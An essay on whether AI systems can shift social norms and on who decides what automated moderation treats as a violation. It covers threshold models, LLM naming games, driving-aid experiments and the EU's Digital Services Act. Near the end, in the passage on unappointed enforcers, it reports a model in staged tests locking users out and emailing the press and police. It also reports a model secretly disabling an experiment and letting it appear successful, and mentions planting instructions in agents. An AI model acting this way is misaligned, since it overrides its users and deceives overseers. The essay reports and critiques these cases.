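Some communities should require agents to file reports as part of their routine, while others should only allow it. Comparing them would help show whether agents are willing to enforce norms or are just following instructions. Owners would have to disclose the instructions they give their agents, because a false report ordered by an owner calls for a different remedy from one an agent made up on its own.

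Penalties should start with a reversible step, such as hiding an agent's posts for a day, since a wrongful removal would cost a real owner money. The test should run for months, so that honest agents make enough mistakes to show whether escalating penalties silence them. Near the end, the researchers should switch off reporting in half the communities that used it and continue the audit. If violations returned at once, that would show the agents had only been avoiding removal.

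## Can AI change what people regard as normal or wrong?

People, like AI agents, may follow a rule only while a system can catch them breaking it. An AI changes a norm when it changes what people expect of one another and the new expectations outlast its involvement. This is harder to achieve and measure than a change in opinion or behaviour.

### Opinions, behaviour and norms

Suppose a firm's employees answer work emails late at night. A chatbot might persuade one of them that this is bad for her, but she may keep answering because her colleagues do and she believes they would think her lazy if she stopped. If the firm installed software that held every message until morning, her behaviour would change, but she might still believe that her colleagues want quick replies. If the software broke down, she would answer at night again. The norm changes only when employees stop believing that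 others answer at night and expect the same of them.

A norm can also change without anyone changing their opinion of it. Suppose 80 of 100 employees privately dislike the late emails, but each believes that most of the others approve. An AI assistant could end the practice by telling them the true figure, or keep it going by telling them a false one.

To show that an AI has changed a norm, researchers have to measure what people do, what they believe others do and what they believe others approve of. They have to measure these before people encounter the AI and again some time after it has gone, and compare the results with those of people who never encountered it. They also have to check that people's behaviour depends on these beliefs about others, for example by asking what they would do if most others stopped behaving that way.

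Yasseri and colleagues similarly distinguish lasting effects on behavior from stable norms. An encounter with a machine has a lasting effect if people keep behaving differently afterward, but a stable norm also requires shared expectations that people reinforce in later dealings with one another. The researchers call for studies that follow people over time to find out whether lasting effects lead to stable norms.

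### Four routes to a changed norm

An AI system could change people's expectations in at least four ways.

- It can sanction selectively. If a moderation system rebukes swearing but ignores sarcasm, onlookers may conclude that sarcasm is acceptable.
- It can change which conduct people see. A feed that shows the ten rudest of 1,000 comments first makes the conduct of 1% look normal.
- It can supply apparent early adopters, such as automated accounts that pose as people who have already taken up a new habit.
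- It can take over a task in which people used to practise a norm. If software writes every thank-you note, people stop practising thanks, and a note no longer tells its recipient much about the sender.

### How one act can decide what a group does

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model helps explain why small interventions of this kind could matter. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others she must see doing something before she does it herself.

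In a hypothetical forum, 100 members have always addressed one another formally. Each will switch to first names once a certain number of others have, and this threshold is different for each member, ranging from 0 to 99. The member with a threshold of 0 uses a first name unprompted. The member with a threshold of 1 then does the same, which makes two examples, enough for the next member. Eventually all 100 use first names.

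Now suppose a filter removes the first informal post before anyone reads it. The member with a threshold of 1 sees no examples, so she stays formal, and so does everyone else. The old norm survives even though 99 members would have dropped it if the others had.

Even a filter that catches few posts can break the chain. Suppose it removes 5% of informal posts at random, and that only each member's first informal post counts. The chain breaks at the first removal, because the next member then sees one example too few to join in. On average this happens after about 20 members have joined in, and the chance that all 100 do so is below 1%. Real groups are less fragile, because several people usually share a threshold and a single missing example stops fewer of them.

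Automated accounts can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone is a little more cautious, so that each threshold is three higher and the lowest is 3. Nobody starts using first names. But if three automated accounts pose as members and use first names, the member with a threshold of 3 follows, then the member with a threshold of 4, and so on until all 100 have changed. A company that controls both the filter and the accounts can therefore keep a norm in place or change it by interfering with only a few acts.

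A faked start has a lasting effect only if the group can sustain the new behaviour without the fakes. Suppose the forum removes the three accounts and members keep checking what others do. The most cautious member, whose threshold is 102, now sees only 99 others writing informally and goes back to formality. That leaves too few examples for the next most cautious member, and so on until everyone is formal again. But if all 100 members had a threshold of 3, each would still see 99 others writing informally, and the new habit would survive.

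The model counts acts but not approval, and it treats thresholds as fixed, although a public rebuke to an early adopter would probably raise everyone else's. It also ignores the possibility that members might discount examples they suspected came from machines. Because nobody can observe people's thresholds directly, the model is more useful for explaining why a norm changed suddenly than for predicting when one will.

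### Committed minorities among people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the early adopters were people working for the researchers. Ten groups of about 20 participants first settled on a shared name for something, and were paid for agreeing. Confederates then joined and always used the same alternative name. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random and varied the confederates' share of the group. Once that share passed a tipping point of about 25%, the confederates consistently overturned the established name.

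That figure applies to one simple task. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports that theoretical models put the tipping point between 10% and 40%. Outside the laboratory, estimates range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership.

The Annenberg School for Communication, Centola's own department, announced the result in *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* as evidence that a committed minority can change which behaviour people regard as acceptable. The announcement mentions less sexual harassment at work as a possible benefit and more online bullying as a possible harm. This goes well beyond what the experiment tested. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others used it, and nobody thought worse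 of a player for using the old one. A harasser, by contrast, gains something from his conduct, and people who object may suffer for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how conventions change, but only suggestive about norms that people enforce.

It does show why automated accounts are a concern. Persuading a quarter of a group to hold out for a new convention is difficult because people get tired of failing to match everyone else, but a program can hold out indefinitely. If 25 automated accounts joined a group of 75 people and passed as human, they would make up a quarter of the total.

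### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar game with language models in place of people. The researchers paired agents within populations of 24, and each agent in a pair chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a larger population.

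Populations of all four models tested settled on a single name. Several names were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. Populations of three of the models had agreed by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The winning names were not random, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. By the third turn the figure was 56%, because the agents reacted differently to equivalent experiences. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents then met M more often, and the preference grew. Testing each agent alone before its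 first interaction would not have revealed this bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in place. At the low end, one agent was enough to convert a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

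Like the names in Centola and colleagues' experiment, these conventions required no sacrifice to follow, and agents could not punish each other for breaking them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. The experiment shows that a group of agents can develop a preference that its members lack individually, but how this would affect people who deal with such a group is still unknown.

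### Reproach and advice

An early field experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, published in 2017, tested whether automated accounts could reduce racist abuse on Twitter. Munger identified white men who had harassed other users with a racist slur, and used accounts he controlled to reproach them. Some of the accounts appeared to belong to a white man and others to a black man, and some had many more followers than others. In data collected over two months, men used the slur significantly less after a reproach from an account that appeared to belong to a white man and had many followers.

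This is valuable evidence because the abuse was real and the men did not know they were in a study. It also suggests that a sanction works better when it seems to come from a respected member of the offender's own group. But a person had written the words, and the men presumably thought a person was speaking to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to criticism from a system they know to be an AI. It also measured how often the men used the slur, which could fall because they feared another public scolding, even if they thought their friends approved as much as before.

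People now also ask chatbots to judge conduct, including other people's. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis in which about 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT sought personal advice or help with decisions about other people. Suppose a woman asks whether her brother was wrong to refuse a loan to a cousin who never repays. If the chatbot excuses him, she may think better of him and tell the family so. Cooperation depends partly on such reputations, so a model that judged thousands of similar disputes in the same way could gradually standardise what counts as a good excuse.

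So far this is an argument about what could happen. To test it, researchers would have to ask people what they thought others would approve of, both before and after they received advice. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Duderstadt and colleagues in which people learned a social norm from non-human agents, with lasting effects on their perceptions. A lasting effect on one person's perception is only part of a norm change, because others in the group have to share that perception.

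### When a machine takes over the practice of a norm

The best evidence for the fourth route comes from driving. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 150 pairs of people controlled small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each player earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly, but a car that left the road to let the other pass slowed down by 75%. Pairs played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

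This is the game of chicken. Suppose a clear run earns 10 points and giving way loses 4 of them. If both players drive straight on, they crash and get 0. If one gives way, that player gets 6 and the other gets 10, so a pair that takes turns averages 8 each. Now add automatic steering that swerves both cars at the last moment, which loses each player 3 points. Two players who drive straight on then get 7 each. Driving straight is better whatever the other player does, since it earns 7 instead of 6 if the other drives straight and 10 instead of 6 if the other gives way. Taking turns would still earn more, but neither player has a selfish reason to give way first, so the aid has turned chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

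Shirado and colleagues compared cars with no aid, with automatic braking, with automatic steering, and with both. In the main experiment, half the pairs of players could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which a player gave way as part of taking turns.

| Driving aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
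| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking stopped the cars but left the players to decide who should give way. Automatic steering made that decision unnecessary, and players who had it drove faster and seldom sent messages. Players with both aids took turns far less than players who had no aid but could send messages. Incentives may not fully explain this difference, because braking made a head-on approach slow enough that taking turns was again in both players' interest. However, the aids had also removed most of the danger of a crash, so players had less reason to bother taking turns.

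In a further experiment with 15 pairs, Shirado and colleagues switched automatic steering off after five rounds and told the players. Over the remaining five rounds, players did not give way significantly more often than if the steering had stayed on. The researchers conclude that the harm to reciprocity persists after the aid is removed. Players who started without the aid and received it later adapted to it quickly.

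It is less clear that a norm collapsed. These pairs had never taken turns, so they had no norm of their own to lose. They may have needed more than five rounds to develop one, or kept driving in a way that had worked for them. With so few pairs, the experiment could also have missed a modest recovery. The researchers did not report what players expected of each other, which is the measurement needed to distinguish habit from a change in norms.

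The loss of reciprocity did not leave players with less money. Among pairs with messages, those with automatic steering earned an average of 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without any aid. The steering was an improvement if taking turns matters only because it gets people to their destinations. The experiment did not test whether taking turns also teaches people to rely on strangers, in which case losing it would be a harm.

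The effect on reciprocity has appeared in a second experiment. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, had 120 pairs play the game with either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Players with physical cars were more inclined to take turns, especially when they could send messages. Automatic steering again discouraged turn-taking, and its effect outweighed the benefit of physical cars.

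A machine's influence on drivers can also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people drove in a simulator with an autonomous car that tried to make them slow down. It succeeded at first, but drivers passed it more often as the experiment went on. This result may differ from those of the other experiments because these drivers could gain by learning to get past the car, whereas a player in the other experiments who gave way first took a loss and could only hope for a favour in return. If so, people will recover more quickly from machine influence that leaves them individually worse off than from influence that has left them without a shared expectation.

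### An AI as one member of a group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) measured expectations in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and a program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program gave all 100 of its tokens every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total.

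The researchers had predicted that people would cooperate less with an AI in the group, but average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 5. Participants' expectations were also similar under both labels. The median participant guessed that others had given 40.8 tokens, when the true figure was 41.0, and thought others believed people should give 45.6. Each participant then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of the same group, and participants from both kinds of group cooperated about equally often. Mutzner and colleagues formally tested only the contributions for equivalence, so the evidence of similarity in expectations and in the later game is weaker.

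By contrast, participants in the study by Makovi and colleagues gave less when they thought all their partners were machines. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that having two other people in the group may have been enough to keep familiar norms in place. Hiding individual contributions may have mattered as much, since nobody could tell whether the AI contributed a lot or was free riding.

The program's behaviour is more useful than its label for judging whether AI can change a norm. Groups with a program that never contributed did not give significantly less than groups with one that always gave everything, so one bad example in four had no clear effect when nobody could see who had set it. This fits the threshold model, in which people respond to acts they can see, but the groups for each type of program were too small to rule out a modest effect. The study also measured expectations only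 once, after the game, and every group contained a program, so it shows that the AI label made little difference but not whether the program changed anyone's idea of what was right.

### Deliberate steering and unintended drift

Some of these changes happen only when someone, such as a government or a company that runs fake accounts, wants to promote a particular norm. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions in some agents in a population to influence the norms of the rest. Investigators can look for such a campaign because it leaves traces, such as coordinated accounts or planted text, and promotes behaviour that benefits somebody.

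Norms can drift without anyone choosing the change. Engineers who design automatic steering, for example, want to prevent crashes and have no view on whether drivers should thank one another. Yasseri and colleagues discuss a proposal by Gu and colleagues (2026) that habits people acquire with chatbots may carry over into how they treat one another. Someone used to an assistant that never objects to being interrupted might start interrupting friends. Gu and colleagues suggest that flattering systems could make this worse, but the evidence does not yet show how long such effects last or how far they spread.

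Drift is harder to detect than steering because nobody knows in advance which norm to watch. Testing each system separately may not help, as the naming game showed. A platform or a public body could instead ask people the same questions every year about a range of ordinary conduct, including what they think others do and approve of. It could then compare heavy users of AI with similar people who use it little. Such a survey could not prove that AI had caused a change, but it could show where an experiment would be worthwhile.

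Influence on norms can also be partly accidental and partly deliberate. A company may design a feed to hold people's attention and later discover that it makes rudeness look normal. If the company keeps the design because it is profitable, the effect is no longer an accident, even though nobody set out to make people ruder.

Some norms about the use of AI come from institutions. In early 2023, for example, several leading scientific journals ruled that a chatbot could not be an author. No institution will decide whether it is insulting to send a condolence letter that a chatbot wrote, so people will work that out from what others do and how they react. In the naming games, one option suddenly took over, although it was no better than the others. If norms about AI settle in a similar way, early and visible examples could matter more than good reasons. AI companies supply many of those examples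 through the features they switch on by default.

### Has AI changed a norm outside the laboratory?

None of the studies described here shows that AI has changed what people regard as normal or wrong. Munger's experiment comes closest, because it took place among real users and tracked them after the reproach, but it did not measure what they expected of one another. The Facebook and Fresno studies did not measure this either.

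The laboratory studies, by contrast, can isolate a cause, and Mutzner and colleagues measured expectations directly, but the groups in these studies lasted for only a single session. A norm that strangers form over ten rounds may disappear when they log off. Norms at work or among friends are backed by years of habit and mutual criticism, so they may be much harder for a machine to shift, and a shift would matter much more.

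This absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because norms could take years to change, and by then most people might use the same systems, leaving researchers without a comparison group. Munger's design is a practical way to start sooner. Researchers could rebuke some abusive posts and leave others alone, then ask each abuser's followers how many of their friends would object to the slur, and ask again a year after the last rebuke. If followers who had seen a rebuke still expected more objections than those who had not, and used the slur less for that reason, the rebukes would have changed a norm.

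## Who decides what counts as a violation?

Anyone who studies or enforces a rule against abusive posts must first decide which posts are abusive. In an automated system this decision is hard to see because designers make it across five tasks that look technical. They word the rule, collect examples, set a threshold, choose a sanction and arrange appeals, and each task settles part of what the rule means.

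### One post, five choices

Suppose a gay man posts a birthday message to a friend on a social network and calls him a slur that many gay men use affectionately among themselves. He has violated the network's policy if it is "no slurs", but probably not if it is "do not demean people for who they are". Legal theorists call the precise wording a rule and the open wording a standard. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice between them allocates power. A rule lets its drafter decide the result in advance, while a standard leaves most of the important choices to whoever applies it. The drafter could add an exception for members of the insulted group, but the AI system enforcing the rule would then have to know or guess who is gay.

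Next, the designer needs labelled examples to train or check the system. She might ask 20 people whether the greeting contains demeaning language, and 12 might say yes. If she instead asked whether its author broke a rule against demeaning language, perhaps only 8 would say yes. The count might be different again if all 20 people were gay men.

A classifier that learned from these answers might score the greeting at 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the question. The designer then has to decide which scores lead to removal. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *M* the harm of leaving a violation up and *W* the harm of removing an innocent post. Leaving the post up has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Removal does less harm when

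*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a greeting that scores 0.6 comes down. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the greeting stays up. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the greeting would come down even if it scored 0.4. Data can't supply *W* and *M*, because they express how much somebody cares about each kind of mistake. The score also predicts how the people who labelled the examples would have voted, which is not quite the probability that the man did wrong.

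The threshold also depends on the sanction. Hiding a post for a day does less harm than closing an account, which would cut the user off from friends, so a designer can justify hiding posts at a lower score.

If he appeals and the form has room for an explanation, he can say that his friend is also gay and took the greeting as a joke. A reviewer may then restore the post. But the system will remove the next birthday greeting like it unless someone corrects the labels, the instructions or the threshold.

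### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

The figures of 12 and 8 are invented, but an early study of labelling, *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), found a gap in the same direction. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments, and collected 2,000 images or short texts for each. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. In each of two conditions, 20 online workers judged each item.

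In the factual condition, workers didn't see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker saw at least one. In the other condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should agree, since the rule depended only on the features.

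The factual method classified more items as violations than the other method did under all four codes. The gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was often wider for contested items. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual workers disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different judgements under the two methods. Telling the factual workers what kind of situation the items were for did not close the gap.

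People who had to give a verdict seem to have given the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a mistaken verdict may harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. A request for a verdict may remind people of the *W* in the threshold.

Models trained on the factual labels were also more severe. Measured against people's verdicts, they were less accurate and produced more false positives under every code than models trained on verdicts. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For forum comments, training a small model on verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by 2.1%.

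The effect was weakest for comments, the material most relevant to moderation, with only 3.5% of individual comments receiving significantly different judgements. All the workers came from one recruitment platform, and the models were far simpler than current ones. A language model that reads the policy itself would not necessarily make the same mistake, but a developer could easily recreate it by asking the model to check for forbidden features and removing any post where it finds one.

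Balagopalan and colleagues reject the idea of collecting only facts to keep labellers' prejudices out of the verdict, partly because facts can carry prejudice too. For example, some systems that predict whether a defendant will reoffend learn from records of who was arrested again, which depend on whom the police choose to arrest. They recommend collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias, although this is more expensive. They also note that verdicts probably vary between groups and cultures, so choosing the labellers means choosing whose norm the machine will enforce.

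### Does a model apply one policy the same way everywhere?

Even a well-labelled policy can change meaning when a language model applies it. Facebook's hate speech policy became steadily more precise until 2025, but Keydar and colleagues argue that language models enforce it more like a standard than a precise rule, so the results depend on context and are hard to predict. They describe the outcome as "rules by the millions", a network of tiny rules that nobody wrote and regulators cannot easily inspect. For example, a model might leave a birthday greeting up when the photograph shows a cake and remove it when it doesn't. In *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, De Gregorio (2023) similarly describes machine learning as a source of rules, because the systems develop norms from experience in a technical space that outsiders can't see into.

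Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Meta's automated systems flagged one video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Meta's experts decided the video was allowed, and in 2024 its Oversight Board, which reviews disputed decisions, agreed. The advantage of that process was that people could see the disagreement and settle it.

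AI moderation systems may disagree with one another about what counts as a violation. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, including general language models and dedicated moderation services, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, and the differences were especially large for some groups. Newer models may agree more closely, but a forum that switches systems may still change which posts count as violations, even if its written rules stay the same.

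Uneven moderation across languages predates today's language models. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) cite internal Meta documents according to which older software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, presumably meaning 77% of the posts it deleted. Their essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology on Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which found errors and bias in labelled data, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke these languages. The first part of the EFF series quotes a warning by the advocacy group GLAAD that systems without nuance can both miss harassment and suppress legitimate LGBTQ posts.

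To test a model properly, researchers would give it one written policy and ask native speakers in several communities to write matching posts, some hostile and some affectionate. They would run each post through it many times and compare the model's inconsistency with the disagreement within a panel from the same community. If gay panellists nearly all approve of a greeting and the model removes it half the time, the model is applying a different policy from the written one, and vague wording alone doesn't explain the removals.

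### Enforcers nobody appointed

A platform chooses to install a moderator, whereas people usually adopt an AI assistant for other work, such as bookkeeping, and may discover only later that it also judges them. Suppose an assistant finds that its user's firm has been paying a planning official's brother. It can refuse to process the next payment, tell the user that the payment looks like a bribe, or write to the police.

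Refusal is the easiest of these to recover from. If the brother is an honest roofer, the user can explain this or make the payment herself. A reproach adds an accusation, but she can still answer it. If the assistant reports her, the accusation goes to people who can investigate or punish her, and she may not know about it. She has no formal way to appeal, and the assistant may have seen only a fraction of the firm's records.

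In tests, AI models have chosen to report people. In May 2025, the AI developer Anthropic described staged situations in which its model Claude Opus 4 found serious wrongdoing, could run commands on a computer and had been told, for example, to act boldly. The model frequently locked users out of their systems or sent evidence to the press and law enforcement.

*Why did my model do that?* describes a less extreme case. A model had to improve an email to potential investors for a company based in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review, which revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance and targeting. Sometimes the model added its concerns to the email, sometimes it refused the task, and sometimes it polished the email as instructed. A user in that position could not have known which norm the model would enforce.

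In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found another response, in which models working on AI research sometimes interfered with experiments they objected to. Most of these models disclosed it, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment, let the run appear successful and admitted this only when asked directly. Secret sabotage is a worse way to enforce a norm than a report, because nobody can contest a penalty they don't know about. Both cases show what models can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

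Some writers want developers to improve such reporting instead of eliminating it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside a company will see evidence of misconduct in its files, messages and logs, and that developers could probably train them to investigate it and report when appropriate. It concedes that people currently see the behaviour as undesirable, but points out that nobody has yet tried to make models good at it. The case is strongest for misconduct by AI companies, because few outsiders can see the evidence.

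Scale is the main difficulty. Suppose a million firms use an AI assistant and 100 of them are committing serious fraud. If the assistant reports 90% of the guilty firms and only 0.1% of the others, it will make 90 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones. A human bookkeeper may be wrong just as often, but she works for a few firms and can lose her job over a reckless accusation.

In the January 2026 version of its published constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to treat unauthorised reporting to outsiders as essentially ruled out for now. Its reasons are that the models' judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. A model may still raise concerns, propose an alternative or decline to continue, and it may report through a channel that someone with the authority to do so has given it.

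The EU's Digital Services Act requires a firm that hosts other people's content to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty does not cover bribery, insults or bad manners. It falls on the firm rather than its AI model, and police and courts can question the firm afterwards.

### Challenging a decision

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has the most detailed rules covered here on how users can challenge a platform's decision. The table summarises the main duties in the text published by the Council of the EU. Most small firms are exempt from the duties on error rates, complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement.

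| Subject | What a platform must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Publish its restrictions in plain language, including how it uses algorithms, and announce significant changes | Users get notice of a change, not a vote |
| Error rates | Report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools | The platform reports on itself |
| Reasons | Tell the author which rule a post broke, what facts it relied on and whether it used automation | Does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising |
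| Complaints | Accept free electronic complaints for at least six months | Concern whether the platform applied its rules correctly |
| Human involvement | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, which it may not leave to automation alone | Does not clearly require a person to read each complaint |
| Outside settlement | Deal in good faith with a certified independent body that the user selects | The body cannot impose a binding result |

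Users can also go to court. The duty to give reasons covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform must tell an author why it is showing a post to fewer people. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily ignore people who keep filing plainly unfounded complaints. This rule has the same purpose as the reliability scores that Ye and Steinhardt tested on AI agents.

Users may find it difficult to use their right to appeal. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) included a finding that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, the Commission found that people could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. In late 2026, the Commission made a set of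 Meta's promises legally binding, giving the company four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Until then, the man who wrote the birthday greeting can appeal but may not be able to explain that it was a joke between friends.

Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement the Act requires. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that people must supervise the complaint system but need not read every complaint, noting that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. They would rather have experts study representative samples and correct the system itself, with an appeal to a human for anyone who loses an entire account.

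The EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly, and whether they can depends on how many people appeal. If people appealed over 1% of those YouTube comments and each case took three minutes, about 1,200 full-time reviewers could handle them. Facebook alone employed about 15,000 moderators when Griffin and Stallman wrote, so their objection about quality is stronger than their objection about numbers. Overworked reviewers tend to defer to software, and their review then adds very little. Sampling would do more to protect the next person who writes an affectionate greeting, but it wouldn't help someone whose case falls outside the sample. A platform could use both sampling and human review of appeals.

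The EFF also proposes regular audits for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and openness about where platforms use automation. It wants software to assist human moderators, while Meta is moving toward replacing them with software.

However, none of these procedures lets users challenge the rule itself. If the network's terms forbid every slur, the man can prove that his greeting was affectionate and still lose. The Act requires platforms to respect freedom of expression when they apply their terms, which gives him an argument, but a complaint won't make the platform reconsider whether the word should be forbidden.

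### Where the authority should rest

One answer is to let the operator decide. It pays for the system, knows how it works and can fix a bad rule within hours. People who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for a small forum with many rivals, but much less so for a network on which someone keeps in touch with everyone she knows. An operator also has commercial reasons for its choices. It might lower the threshold for removing posts to please advertisers, and users would have no way of knowing why their jokes had started to disappear.

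The people who live under a norm usually understand it better than the operator does. Gay users, for example, know when a slur is affectionate, and they bear most of the harm if a system penalizes affectionate use or allows abuse. If they helped set the rule, it would also be more reasonable to treat its sanctions as an expression of their disapproval. But it is hard to decide who belongs to the community, and the most active members may outvote others, such as gay men who hate the word and want it gone. Members' consent settles how they may talk to one another, but it doesn't justify abuse of outsiders, which a community may also approve of.

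Elected governments can protect those outsiders, and they can force even the largest company to give reasons. Courts offer a hearing before someone the platform does not pay. But a government that can define abuse can include criticism of itself in the definition. Leibo and colleagues had this danger in mind when they imagined a state that requires chatbots to rebuke rudeness. The EFF likewise asks lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or suppress particular speech. Legislation is also too slow to keep up with the changing meaning of a slur.

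Hadfield and her co-authors argue that AI agents will need new classification institutions to tell them which acts are punishable, in a form agents can understand and at the speed and scale at which they operate. An agent that moderates a forum could ask such an institution whether a particular greeting is acceptable there, and every other agent would get the same answer. To be democratic, the institution would have to hear from the people it affects, and they would ultimately have to control it.

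Such a body could settle new cases far faster than a legislature and would not depend on the operator's interests. It would also make mistakes on a larger scale. If a thousand agents consulted it about a slur and it ruled wrongly, they would all repeat the error, with no dissenting moderator left to reveal it. Whoever controlled the institution would control every agent's rulings. The proposal is right to require popular control, but achieving it is the hardest part, and a fast institution could issue millions of rulings before voters noticed the first bad one.

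No single body has to make all five choices. A legislature can require operators to give reasons and hear appeals without ruling on any particular word, as the Digital Services Act largely does. Members of a community can supply the labels and decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The operator can then use their answers to set a threshold and publish the results. Outsiders targeted by a post need a separate right to complain, because the community may not speak for them. This division leaves disputes about where each role ends, but engineers don't have to settle what a word means, and legislators don't have to settle how a model should score it.

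### Testing whether a community can still change its rule

A community's vote to change a rule has little effect if the AI system keeps enforcing the old one. Researchers could test for this by collecting 100 affectionate uses of a slur and 100 hostile ones, with community members confirming which are which. Suppose the system removes 90 of the affectionate posts and 95 of the hostile ones, and members then vote to permit affectionate use. If a month later the system removes 5 affectionate posts and 94 hostile ones, the vote has changed the rule it enforces. If it still removes 60 affectionate posts, the labels from before the vote are affecting its decisions more than the vote is. If it removes only 30 hostile posts, it is allowing most of the abuse that the new rule still prohibits.

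Researchers should run the same posts through the system whenever the operator updates its model, even if nobody has voted on the rule. If removals jumped from 5 to 40, an engineering decision would have changed the norm. Researchers should also run the same test in a similar community that kept its rule, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

Whether members can discover that they want a change is harder to measure, because a filter that removes every slur used affectionately also hides how few members mind. The operator could let through a small random sample of disputed posts, give readers a way to object, and publish how many did. It could also publish posts that were restored on appeal, with their authors' permission. If members questioned a rule because of this information, voted to change it, and then saw the system apply it differently, that would be evidence of real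 control. Reversing the change later should be no harder than making it, in case the new rule turns out worse.
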